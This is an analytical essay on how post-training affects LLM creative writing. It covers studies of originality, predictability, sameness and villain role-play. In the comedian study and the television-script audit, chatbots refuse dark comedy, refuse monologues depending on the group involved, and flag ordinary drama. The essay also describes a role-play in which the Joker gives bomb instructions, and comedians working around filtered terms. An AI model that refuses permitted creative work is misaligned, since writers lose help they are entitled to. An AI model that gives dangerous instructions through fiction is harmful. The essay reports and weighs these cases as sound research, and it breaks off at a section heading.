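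In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern blames RLHF for making chat models "boring & uncreative". Gwern argues that a dull story from a chat model sets only a lower bound on what the underlying model can write. That is right, but a lower bound doesn't show how much better the underlying model is, so Gwern's conclusion that it must be "much better" needs a test of that model.

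Gwern also distinguishes censorship from a loss of creativity. People would expect a company to stop its model from writing pornography or drug recipes, but they wouldn't expect the model to have trouble writing unrhymed poems. Gwern suspects that the tendency to rhyme comes from the way models split words into fragments, combined with RLHF or the tastes of raters. RLHF can include safety judgments, but raters would have no safety reason to mark down free verse.

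### Twelve poetry contests

West and Potts tested the claim on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1. They compared the base model with two assistants built on it: Llama-Instruct, which had Meta's post-training, and one trained with the full Tulu 3 recipe. All three wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers took five random poems from each model and held separate contests for originality, pleasantness and preference, so that a question about one quality wouldn't influence answers about another.

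Online workers made 60 pairwise comparisons in each of the 12 contests, 720 in all. To rank the 15 poems in a contest, West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each poem a strength s and assumes that

P(poem i beats poem j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A poem with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. Fitting the strengths to the results ranks all the poems, even though many pairs are never compared. The table shows how many comparisons each model won.

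| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the coffee poem that won on originality, which begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". An assistant's poem beginning "Rich aroma fills the air" won on pleasantness. Workers' preferences followed pleasantness more than originality. The base model's median rank on preference was 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three, so about half its poems finished in the bottom third.

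### How far the contests can be trusted

If the three models were equally original, the base model would have a (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81, chance of winning all four originality contests. Its four wins are fairly good evidence that it is more original, because it was already the likely winner under the claim being tested. However, the evidence comes from four topics and a single base model.

Any single win may be due to luck. Each contest had 60 pairwise comparisons among 15 poems, so each poem appeared in about eight. If all 15 were equally original, each would have a 14% chance of winning at least six of its eight comparisons by luck, so about two poems per contest would look like clear favourites. But this luck should help all three models equally, so it is a less likely explanation for the base model's four wins than for a single win.

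A contest also rewards a model's best poem rather than its average one. Suppose an assistant's five poems deserve scores of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a base model's deserve 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The base model has the winning poem, but its average is 4.2 and the assistant's is 5.4. West and Potts chose this design because people usually judge art by its best examples. The design suits a poet who plans to generate fifty drafts and keep one, but someone who asks for a single poem will probably get one more typical of the model.

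Repetition may have affected the originality contests too. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and three of its five about coffee have the same first line. A worker who had just read one of these poems might well have found the next unoriginal, even if it would have seemed fresh on its own. The base model's winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power" and could pass for minor Victorian verse, so it was original only in comparison with the 14 poems beside it.

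The models also received different prompts. West and Potts note that they may have reworded the instructions for the base model, which often needs more context, while Llama-Instruct's prompt described it as an expert at following instructions. The poems were too short to test plot or character. The judges were not selected for expertise in poetry, and experts can judge differently. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts strongly preferred human prose to AI prose at first, but preferred the AI prose after the models were fine-tuned on books.

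With those reservations, the contests are reasonable evidence that post-training made Llama 3.1's short poems seem less original and more pleasant to ordinary readers. They don't isolate the effect of safety training.

The assistants' poems show one hint of softening. The paper's appendix prints all the contest entries on coffee and sleep. Three of the base model's ten poems mention death or poison, including one in which coffee tempts the drinker to add "a drop of poison". None of the assistants' 20 mentions either. Safety training could have caused this difference, but so could raters who prefer pleasant poems, and the sample is small.

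West and Potts's other experiments suggest a more general cause. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the assistants chose 7 far too often, while the base model's choices were much more evenly spread. West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probability of each move. The table gives each 70-billion-parameter model's percentage of rounds won minus its percentage lost.

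| Model | Net result |
|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 |
| Tulu after preference optimisation | −34.0 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 |

The assistants lost more games of rock-paper-scissors than the base models because their moves were easier to predict. There is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage playing scissors, so post-training can evidently make a model predictable even where harm isn't an issue. A similar effect probably explains at least part of the poetry result, though safety training could also have contributed.

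### The base model's weaknesses

Base models are also more likely to produce poor writing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, had the Llama 3 8B base model and its assistant version each answer a set of open-ended requests ten times. On average, the base model gave 8.13 distinct replies out of ten, compared with 2.58 for the assistant. But a reward model rated the quality of the base model's replies at 1.28 and the assistant's at 7.62. These scores probably exaggerate the difference in quality, because reward models learn from the same kind of preferences that shape assistants.

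Wang and colleagues then had the two models write each text together, switching between them word by word. In one version, the assistant supplies function words such as "and" and "if", and the base model takes over where its predictions include several plausible next words. Their best version improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method, and human evaluation supported the result. A text can therefore combine an assistant's competence with a base model's range to some extent. If so, better quality did not require losing all the variety that post-training removed.

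### Surprise in professional fiction

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured how predictable stories are to language models, whereas West and Potts asked people which poems were original. Sui tested 28 models on two collections of short fiction, one from *The New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. Each model received a story up to a certain point and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. Sui then used the same model to calculate the average surprise (the logarithm of perplexity) of both versions. The value for the author's sentence was divided by the value for the model's continuation, so a ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising to the model. The table gives the median ratios for some of the models on the *New Yorker* stories.

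| Model | Base | After instruction training | After training to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | – |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | – |
| OLMo-3-32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

Human sentences were more surprising to the models than the models' own sentences, and post-training widened this gap significantly in 18 of 22 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-trained version. But human sentences were already more than twice as surprising to the base models, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Post-training raised the ratio of human to model surprise by 38% in the smallest OLMo-2 model and by only 8% in the largest.

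Llama 3.1's assistant version never won on originality in the poetry contests, yet in Sui's test the 8-billion-parameter assistant was no more predictable to itself than its base model. The contests used a larger version, which may account for the difference. Sui also gave the models only the raw story text, without the chat format and instructions that the poetry assistants received, so Sui's assistants may have behaved more like base models. The predictability Sui measured may also have little to do with what readers call originality.

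Much of the gap between human authors and models arises because each model scored its own writing, which it can easily predict. Sui checked this by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score the continuations of four other assistants. The human sentences were still more surprising, but only by 2% to 16%. The result was more robust on another of Sui's measures, which compares how well a model predicts a sentence with and without the preceding story. By this measure, the assistants' sentences still followed more closely from the story than the human authors' did.

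The check with an outside scorer didn't include base models, so it can't confirm that post-training widened the gap. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides better evidence. It used unrelated base models to score stories from two model families and found that the stories became more predictable after post-training. Nearly all of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

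Sui tested whether more surprising passages were also better by scoring their quality with a reward model trained on expert preferences, not with human readers. The average correlation between surprise and quality was 0.07 for human continuations and 0.11 for the models' continuations. Correlations of that size account for only about 1% of the variation in quality rankings, though Sui calls the link strong. In about a third of the tests, quality peaked at a high level of surprise and then fell, which fits the idea that good fiction is unpredictable up to a point.

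Sui suggests that developers train models to avoid uncertain statements to prevent factual errors, and that this habit carries over into fiction. That explanation concerns accuracy rather than harm, as does the trade-off between creative writing and hallucination in HARPO. The pattern also isn't limited to fiction. In a further test of eight assistants, the ratio was about the same for creative writing (3.11) as for student essays (3.07) and news (3.31), though the models stuck more closely to the preceding text in stories.

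### Developers' priorities

Prose can also get worse because a company puts its effort elsewhere. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had "limited bandwidth". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reported that weeks of similar complaints had preceded the event.

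Altman promised that later GPT-5 models would write better, and didn't mention safety training in the quoted remarks. His account is plausible, and he was in a position to know what OpenAI had worked on, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The complaint differs from the one in *I Am Code*: users found GPT-5.2 hard to read, whereas Rich's circle found ChatGPT flat and polite. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 were both finished assistants, so the decline between them doesn't show what either model lost when it was trained to be an assistant. OpenAI may also have changed its safety training between the two, so neglect of prose might be only part of the explanation.

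## Refusals and softened dark material

Safety training teaches models to be careful with violence, sex, cruelty and prejudice, so if it makes fiction worse, the damage should be easiest to find in writing about those subjects. Comedians deal with all of them, and researchers in an early study asked comedians about this directly.

### Comedians and chatbots in 2023

Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended a three-hour workshop at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and the rest attended similar ones online. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to write usable material with a chatbot, filled in questionnaires, and then joined an hour-long group discussion. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5, while the online groups chose between ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

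One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, which combines ratings of qualities such as enjoyment, expressiveness and whether the results were worth the effort. It runs from 0 to 100, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. The average was 54.6 (standard deviation 18.1). The December groups averaged 60 and the August group 50, but with only ten people from each month, the difference wasn't significant. Full-time stand-up comedians gave lower scores than improvisers and actors.

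Most participants enjoyed the session but took no pride in what they had written. Six called the output bland or generic, and one participant described it as "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The chatbots were more useful for writing a quick first draft or structuring a sketch, and the comedians added the jokes themselves.

Seven participants reported trouble with sexual, dark or offensive material. One, who writes dark comedy, said the chatbot seemed to take the dark material as a sign of suicidal intent and stopped helping. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while a third asked for one by a white man and got it. A fourth could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find ways around them. Participants concluded that the filtering erased minority groups and their perspectives,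 which they called a form of censorship.

A study like this can show which subjects the chatbot refused to joke about and how the refusals interfered with working comedians' writing. Several said they normally write freely and cut the offensive parts later, but the chatbot left those parts out before they had explored the idea. Audience ratings of finished jokes would not have revealed that problem. But the comedians never used a version without safety training, so they couldn't know how much funnier it would have been. They also blamed the bland jokes on narrow training data and the models' lack of personal experience or any sense of the audience.

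The number of complaints is a poor guide to how common the problems were. Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about stereotypes, blandness, censorship and missing context, and raised all four in their discussion questions, which may have prompted more complaints. The choice of participants may have reduced the number, since people who already perform with AI are probably more forgiving of it.

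The two monologues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they differ mainly in the identity of the character. Still, two people may have worded their requests differently, and a chatbot can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested a related idea more systematically by giving GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users. The model was more likely to refuse younger, female and Asian-American users who asked for censored or illegal information. This makes the comedians' suspicion more plausible, although the experiment varied the identity of the user rather than the subject of the text.

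These chatbots are long out of date, but the complaint has outlived them, as Li, Qu and Chang's 2026 sessions with Gemini showed.

### Television scripts and a moderation filter

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) began when ChatGPT kept refusing to write scripts from the synopses of existing television shows. The researchers collected synopses for the first seasons of 100 popular American shows and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from them. They ran these scripts, and 81 real ones, through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that scores text in 11 categories, including violence, sexual content and harassment, and flags anything that passes a threshold in any of them.

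| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Violence was the most common reason for a flag. The filter flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14. It seems to have been badly suited to popular drama.

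Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would block much of what appears in mainstream television, a stronger claim than their data support. In the chat interface of the time, some flagged text stayed visible under an orange warning, while other text disappeared behind a red notice. The moderation endpoint's yes-or-no flags don't distinguish between the two. They also don't directly measure the effects of safety training, because the filter was outside the model.

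Length alone could explain the whole gap between 69% and 18%, so the gap doesn't show that the models softened the stories. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times the 576 words for generated scripts in an early test. If each 576-word stretch of a real script had the same 18.6% chance of triggering the filter as a GPT-3.5 script, the chance that at least one of 20 stretches would trigger it would be 1 − 0.814²⁰, or about 98%. The real figure depends on how the filter handles long texts and on how violent scenes cluster.

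Comparing the scripts with their prompts gives better evidence of softening. When the prompt contained a long, scene-by-scene synopsis, the filter flagged the prompt more often than the script GPT-4 wrote from it. GPT-4 had apparently left out some of the violence or sex. It may have toned down the material, or it may have dropped whole scenes to fit several paragraphs of plot into a short script. Nobody evaluated the scripts' quality or how closely they followed the synopses.

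Some of GPT-4's "scripts" were refusals, which contain nothing for the filter to flag, so the small drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is hard to interpret.

Some refusals may have followed company policy. Mahomed and colleagues describe OpenAI's guidelines in 2023 as banning explicit content, references to self-harm and other sensitive material. If a model refuses a scene its developer has banned, the writer loses the scene because of the rule, and better training would not restore it. Comparing refusals requires knowing which rules applied on the day of the test, and these can change quickly. Within weeks of the audit, OpenAI had replaced the filter with a version that behaved quite differently in preliminary tests.

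### How users react to refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compares the 8% win rate of ethical refusals in Pasch's Chatbot Arena data with a 36% win rate without a refusal. Each vote compared two different models, so a model that refused might also have written worse in general.

Kireyev compared conversations in which the same model refused a request and answered a nearly identical one, which can happen because models choose their words partly at random. He used logs from 15 models and recorded whether the user wrote again after the first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

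One of those six, GPT-3.5, had an estimate of +8.2 points, with a wide margin of error. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. A novelist who rewords a murder scene three times before the model accepts it would also count as engaged, so continuing a conversation doesn't necessarily mean the user is satisfied. The logs cover risky requests of all kinds, and the effect of refusals varied with the population of users, so we can't infer from these figures how novelists in particular respond.

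The wording of a refusal also matters. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated answers. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. Votes and ratings can therefore show how unpleasant a refusal was, but they are weak evidence of whether the model was right to refuse.

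### Playing villains

The most detailed test of softening is Moral RolePlay, the source of the villain scores mentioned earlier. Yi and colleagues took 800 characters from 325 fictional scenes, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels range from moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, to villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels and labelled each character's traits.

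| Level | Mean fidelity to the character |
|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily being malicious | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains, who set out to cause harm | 2.62 |

Each model received instructions to act as an expert actor, along with a description of the character and the scene. LLM judges then listed every inconsistency in the performance and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

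S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of all the faults, D_m is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of making mistakes in a long scene.

In one printed example, two models play Maeve, a scheming fairy queen who wants to get into a rival's tower. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, lost 4 points for a reckless provocation. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 5 points because its Maeve gave away valuable information and 3 because she snarled and raged. Before the bonus for turns, GLM-4.6 scored 2.6 (5 − 2 − 0.4) and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.5 (5 − 4 − 0.5).

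By this formula, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is modest. One extra fault of the lowest severity per character would lower the score by about that much. A gap of about the same size would also appear, without any loss of fidelity, if villains had spoken four fewer turns of dialogue on average.

The decline appeared whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as someone playing the role, and letting models reason first did not remove it. Nearly three-quarters of the drop came between the flawed heroes and the egoists, with little further loss for outright villains, so the difficulty begins with selfish characters.

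### Whether safety training explains the weak villains

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned, ranked much lower on villains than in general chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.56 on villains and Claude Opus 4.1 2.48. But Grok 4, from a company with a reputation for looser restrictions, scored 2.54, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lowest, at 2.41 and 2.33.

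A model's villain score also reflects how well it plays characters in general, so the drop from its paragon score to its villain score is a fairer test. The paper's appendix gives the scores needed to calculate this drop for seven models, each tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Fall without reasoning | Fall with reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
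| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The Claude models' scores fall more than most, which fits the explanation, but Grok's equally large fall does not fit it. The highest and lowest averages differ by only 0.20, and switching reasoning on changed Qwen's fall by 0.21, so the ranking could easily change. Even a stable ranking couldn't settle the question without data on how much safety training each model received.

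The penalties for individual traits are also less clear than the paper suggests. On average, judges deducted 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Deceitful and hypocritical villains were among the hardest to play, with penalties of about 3.5. But loyal characters also had high penalties, even though there is no obvious reason for safety training to suppress loyalty. The average was 3.43 for loyal paragons, slightly more than the 3.39 for manipulative villains, and 3.74 for loyal villains.

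Some of the nastiest characters were easy for models to portray. Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, had an average penalty of only 1.29. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than aggression, which would explain why Begbie is easier than Maeve. Schemers may also be harder to write in general. Begbie can say what he wants and threaten anyone who objects, whereas Maeve has to hide her aim from her rival while the reader sees it. Testing the same scenes on a base model would help separate these explanations. If the base model also made Maeve shout instead of scheme, safety training would be an unlikely cause.

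No human raters checked the LLM judges' scores. If the judges were lenient towards softened villains, the true decline would be larger than it looks. But they could also have been too strict about villains, perhaps because devious behaviour is harder to recognise as in character.

### Training models on villains

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogues, varying the share of villains in the data from 0% to 50%. As that share rose, the models did better on role-play tests and worse on tests of offensiveness and bias.

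This experiment is better evidence of a trade-off than a ranking of finished assistants, because the copies started from the same model. But it doesn't show that safety training makes models write worse villains. It added training on villains without changing any safety training, and the added training would probably improve a model's villains whether or not safety training had made them worse. The safety tests were also multiple-choice, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model wrote more harmful dialogue.

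Tang and colleagues then tried to improve role-play and safety together. They trained a model to write a target score for each before replying, and to match its reply to those scores. Next, they collected 4,886 exchanges closely related to the villains' storylines, generated 20 replies to each, and trained on the replies that a safety reward model rated highly. They wanted the model to be more careful when a user's question came close to the villain's crimes and freer otherwise.

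On Llama 3 8B, the full method raised the role-play score from 0.593 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.633, and the safety score from 0.550 to 0.649. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, safety rose from 0.645 to 0.722, but role-play fell from 0.673 to 0.644. The first step alone had improved both of Mistral's scores, so the drop in role-play came with the extra safety examples. Careful training can apparently avoid the trade-off in some models, but not reliably.

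One of the paper's success stories softens a villain. A user asks a character who thrives on chaos whether he ever feels remorse. He denies it, then adds that he never targets "innocent lives for fun". The paper presents this as the model adapting to a harmful topic. But the user asked only about the character's feelings, so the answer makes the villain less frightening without withholding any dangerous information.

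### The case for restraint

The same paper also shows why developers don't let fictional characters say anything at all. In its opening example, a user plays a game with the Joker, who gives detailed bomb-making instructions as part of the plot. The instructions would work just as well outside the game. In a second version, the Joker talks about his philosophy and motives instead, and the story continues. Readers of a thriller need to believe that the bomber knows his trade, but a writer can convince them without a usable recipe, so leaving it out does the story little harm. Similarly, readers of the poisoner's story need to know that the narrator put something in the tea, and perhaps how calmly he stirred it, but not the dose.

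This argument covers dangerous instructions but not cruelty, offence or a refusal to repent. For those, the better argument is that a chatbot has very little context. A comedian performs for an audience that chose to come, perhaps after a content warning, and has to answer for the joke. Mirowski and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model usually lacks this context, and that people may not accept a reclaimed slur from a machine that belongs to no group. The lack of context also bears on the dark comedian's complaint. Some people who write to a chatbot about suicide are drafting a routine and others are in danger, and mistaking someone in danger for a comedian is much worse than spoiling a joke.

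Users' age is another reason for caution. OpenAI's terms allowed users as young as 13 at the time of the television audit, so flagging scripts meant for adults was defensible. Flagging half of the TV-PG scripts is harder to defend. Many adults may also prefer gentler writing, as did the raters in West and Potts's contests who favoured pleasant poems over original ones. That preference supports a mild default when a request leaves the tone open, but not changing the ending for someone who has asked for a murderer without regrets.

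Some of the comedians wanted to control the filters themselves, and one argued that writers could discard anything they didn't like. That works for an offensive joke, which does no harm if it is never shared, but not for bomb instructions, because the person who asked for them may intend to use them.

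## Sameness across many outputs

Suppose ten people each ask a chatbot for a story about a woman selling her late father's boat. In every story she clears out the cabin, finds a letter he never sent, and decides to keep the boat. The wording, harbour and family history differ, and all ten stories are good. Each person reads only one story, so the average rating doesn't reflect the repetition.

Someone reading ten stories that all include a letter would expect it by the third. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives a real example, in which GPT-4 wrote 100 continuations of the opening of Franz Kafka's story *Give It Up* and the word "bakery" kept appearing. The paper observes that any one output may seem compelling and new, but reading many of them is deflating.

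Readers can only detect sameness by comparing stories from the same model, but the usual pairwise comparison puts one model's story beside another's. If eight of the ten boat stories share a plot, 28 of the 45 possible pairs match, so a reader given two of the ten at random has a 62% chance of seeing the repetition.

### What happened to one model's stories

*Narrative Flattening*, the checkpoint study described earlier, is the most detailed attempt to find where in training variety disappears. Li and colleagues compared four checkpoints of OLMo, an openly documented 32-billion-parameter model: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. They cut off each of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker* at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They also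 used 230 stories from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing website.

Programs did all the scoring. To measure movement between themes, one program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. The unevenness of a continuation is then

unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / mean distance

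An author who spends a page in a kitchen and then skips ten years scores high, while one who moves the story forward by the same amount in every sentence scores low. A second program labeled each sentence with an emotion, using "conflict" for anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. Style variance measures how much the continuations differ from one another in style, relative to the human endings. The table gives the *New Yorker* results.

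| | Human | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of theme, compared with human | – | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |
| Conflict (share of sentences) | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear or nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness or loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
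| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The finished assistant's stories moved between themes in slightly larger steps, on average, than the human authors' stories, so they were more regular but not slower. They also contained much less anger and disgust. Safety training might well have that effect, but fear and sadness were above the human level, which would be odd if the cause were training that discourages dark material. The experiment covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training.

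Only the later checkpoints had received an instruction to continue the story, so Li and colleagues tested its effect by giving it to the base model too. They recalculated every figure for this check, so the numbers differ from those in the table. On *New Yorker* stories, the instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 to 0.70, compared with 0.37 for the finished assistant. Most of the fall in style variance therefore came from the prompt.

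The theme result holds up much better when the base model is given the instruction. The base model's unevenness rose from 0.093 without the instruction to 0.100 with it, almost the human value of 0.101, while the finished assistant's was 0.079. The instruction also explains only a small part of the lost emotion. Conflict and surprise together made up 79.0% of the base model's sentences without the instruction and 68.9% with it, compared with 20.7% of the finished assistant's.

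The later checkpoints all had the same instructions, so comparisons among them are cleaner. Li and colleagues measured how much the five continuations of a single opening differed in style. This variation was 55% lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, then rose slightly in the last stage.

### Flattening or good editing

Post-training may simply edit the base model's prose, since a good editor also cuts excess emotion, smooths erratic pacing and makes the style consistent. Li and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. The first is that post-training overshoots, leaving the model farther from human emotion than it was at the start. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly, as the base model was 15.5 percentage points below the human level and the finished assistant 16.4 above it. On conflict, the base model was 26.7 points too high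 and the assistant 12.3 too low, so training brought it closer to *The New Yorker*. Training also brought it closer on surprise and curiosity.

Their second and better reply is that post-training moved the model away from a professionally edited style, that of the *New Yorker* stories. On a measure of stylistic distance between collections, the gap from these stories grew from 0.25 for the base model to 0.41 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.52 at the end of post-training. The assistant also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection it was continuing, and a single style would not improve both *The New Yorker* and an amateur website. The largest distance between any two human collections was 0.61, but between any two sets of the assistant's continuations it was 0.01.

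Three other model families showed the same drop in conflict and surprise between base model and assistant, but didn't fall as far below the human level. On *New Yorker* stories, Qwen2.5's share fell from 67.6% to 38.9%, close to the human figure of 41.0%. Llama 3.1 fell to 35.3% and Gemma 3 to 32.8%.

Li and colleagues did not test the stories on readers and make no claim about their quality. Readers might not notice a 22% fall in thematic unevenness, or they might enjoy the steadier pace.

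### People writing with the same model

Variety can also shrink when people do most of the writing. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order, and some writers did more than one session. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. They accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

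The researchers had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much wording those points shared with the points of other essays on the same topic. The share of unique points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every threshold they tried. The table shows the results for one threshold.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
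|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Unique five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. The writers' own sentences stayed just as varied, so the extra similarity came from InstructGPT's text. This is useful evidence because the same people wrote in all three conditions, but the essays were not fiction and no person judged how alike they were. The result also reflects training on human feedback in general, not safety training specifically, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

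In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which some people received story ideas from a language model before writing. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the stories were more similar to each other than stories written without help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the model while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

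The way Doshi and Hauser collected ratings shows how both results can be true. In their published data, 600 people evaluated 293 stories, and nobody evaluated more than six. Those readers could judge whether a story was enjoyable, but they couldn't easily tell from six stories how often an idea recurred across the collection. The experiment compared writing with and without AI ideas, so it doesn't show whether a base model, or a model without safety training, would have supplied more varied ideas.

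Other studies of people working with AI have mostly found the same loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools earlier experiments, found that variety was 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI (95% interval 0.40 to 1.33). This estimate rests on only six results, from 1,017 participants, and falls to 0.66 without one outlier. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that existing studies cover a few fixed combinations of model, task and users, and mainly show that variety can fall. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a range of personas can offset the loss.

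### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that much of this sameness comes from the raters whose preferences train the models, because raters systematically favour familiar text, an effect well known in cognitive psychology. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises their result, raters tend to prefer the reply to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both replies are equally correct. Collecting more preferences of the same kind would not correct this bias, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also reproduce it.

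The reward formula given earlier for InstructGPT shows how a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose a rater's score for answer y is its quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_SFT(y | x). With the brake β in place, the model that earns the highest reward is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( q(x, y) / β )

If all the answers are equally good, q makes no difference and only the exponent changes their shares. Suppose the supervised model gives the boat story its unsent letter 40% of the time and uses each of six other plots 10% of the time. The letter's share rises to 73% when α equals β, and to 91% when α is twice β. This happens even if no rater dislikes the other six plots or thinks about harm. Judgments of harmlessness could narrow the choice further if raters gave a low score to any plot in which the daughter burns the boat for the insurance.

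### Elias and the lighthouse

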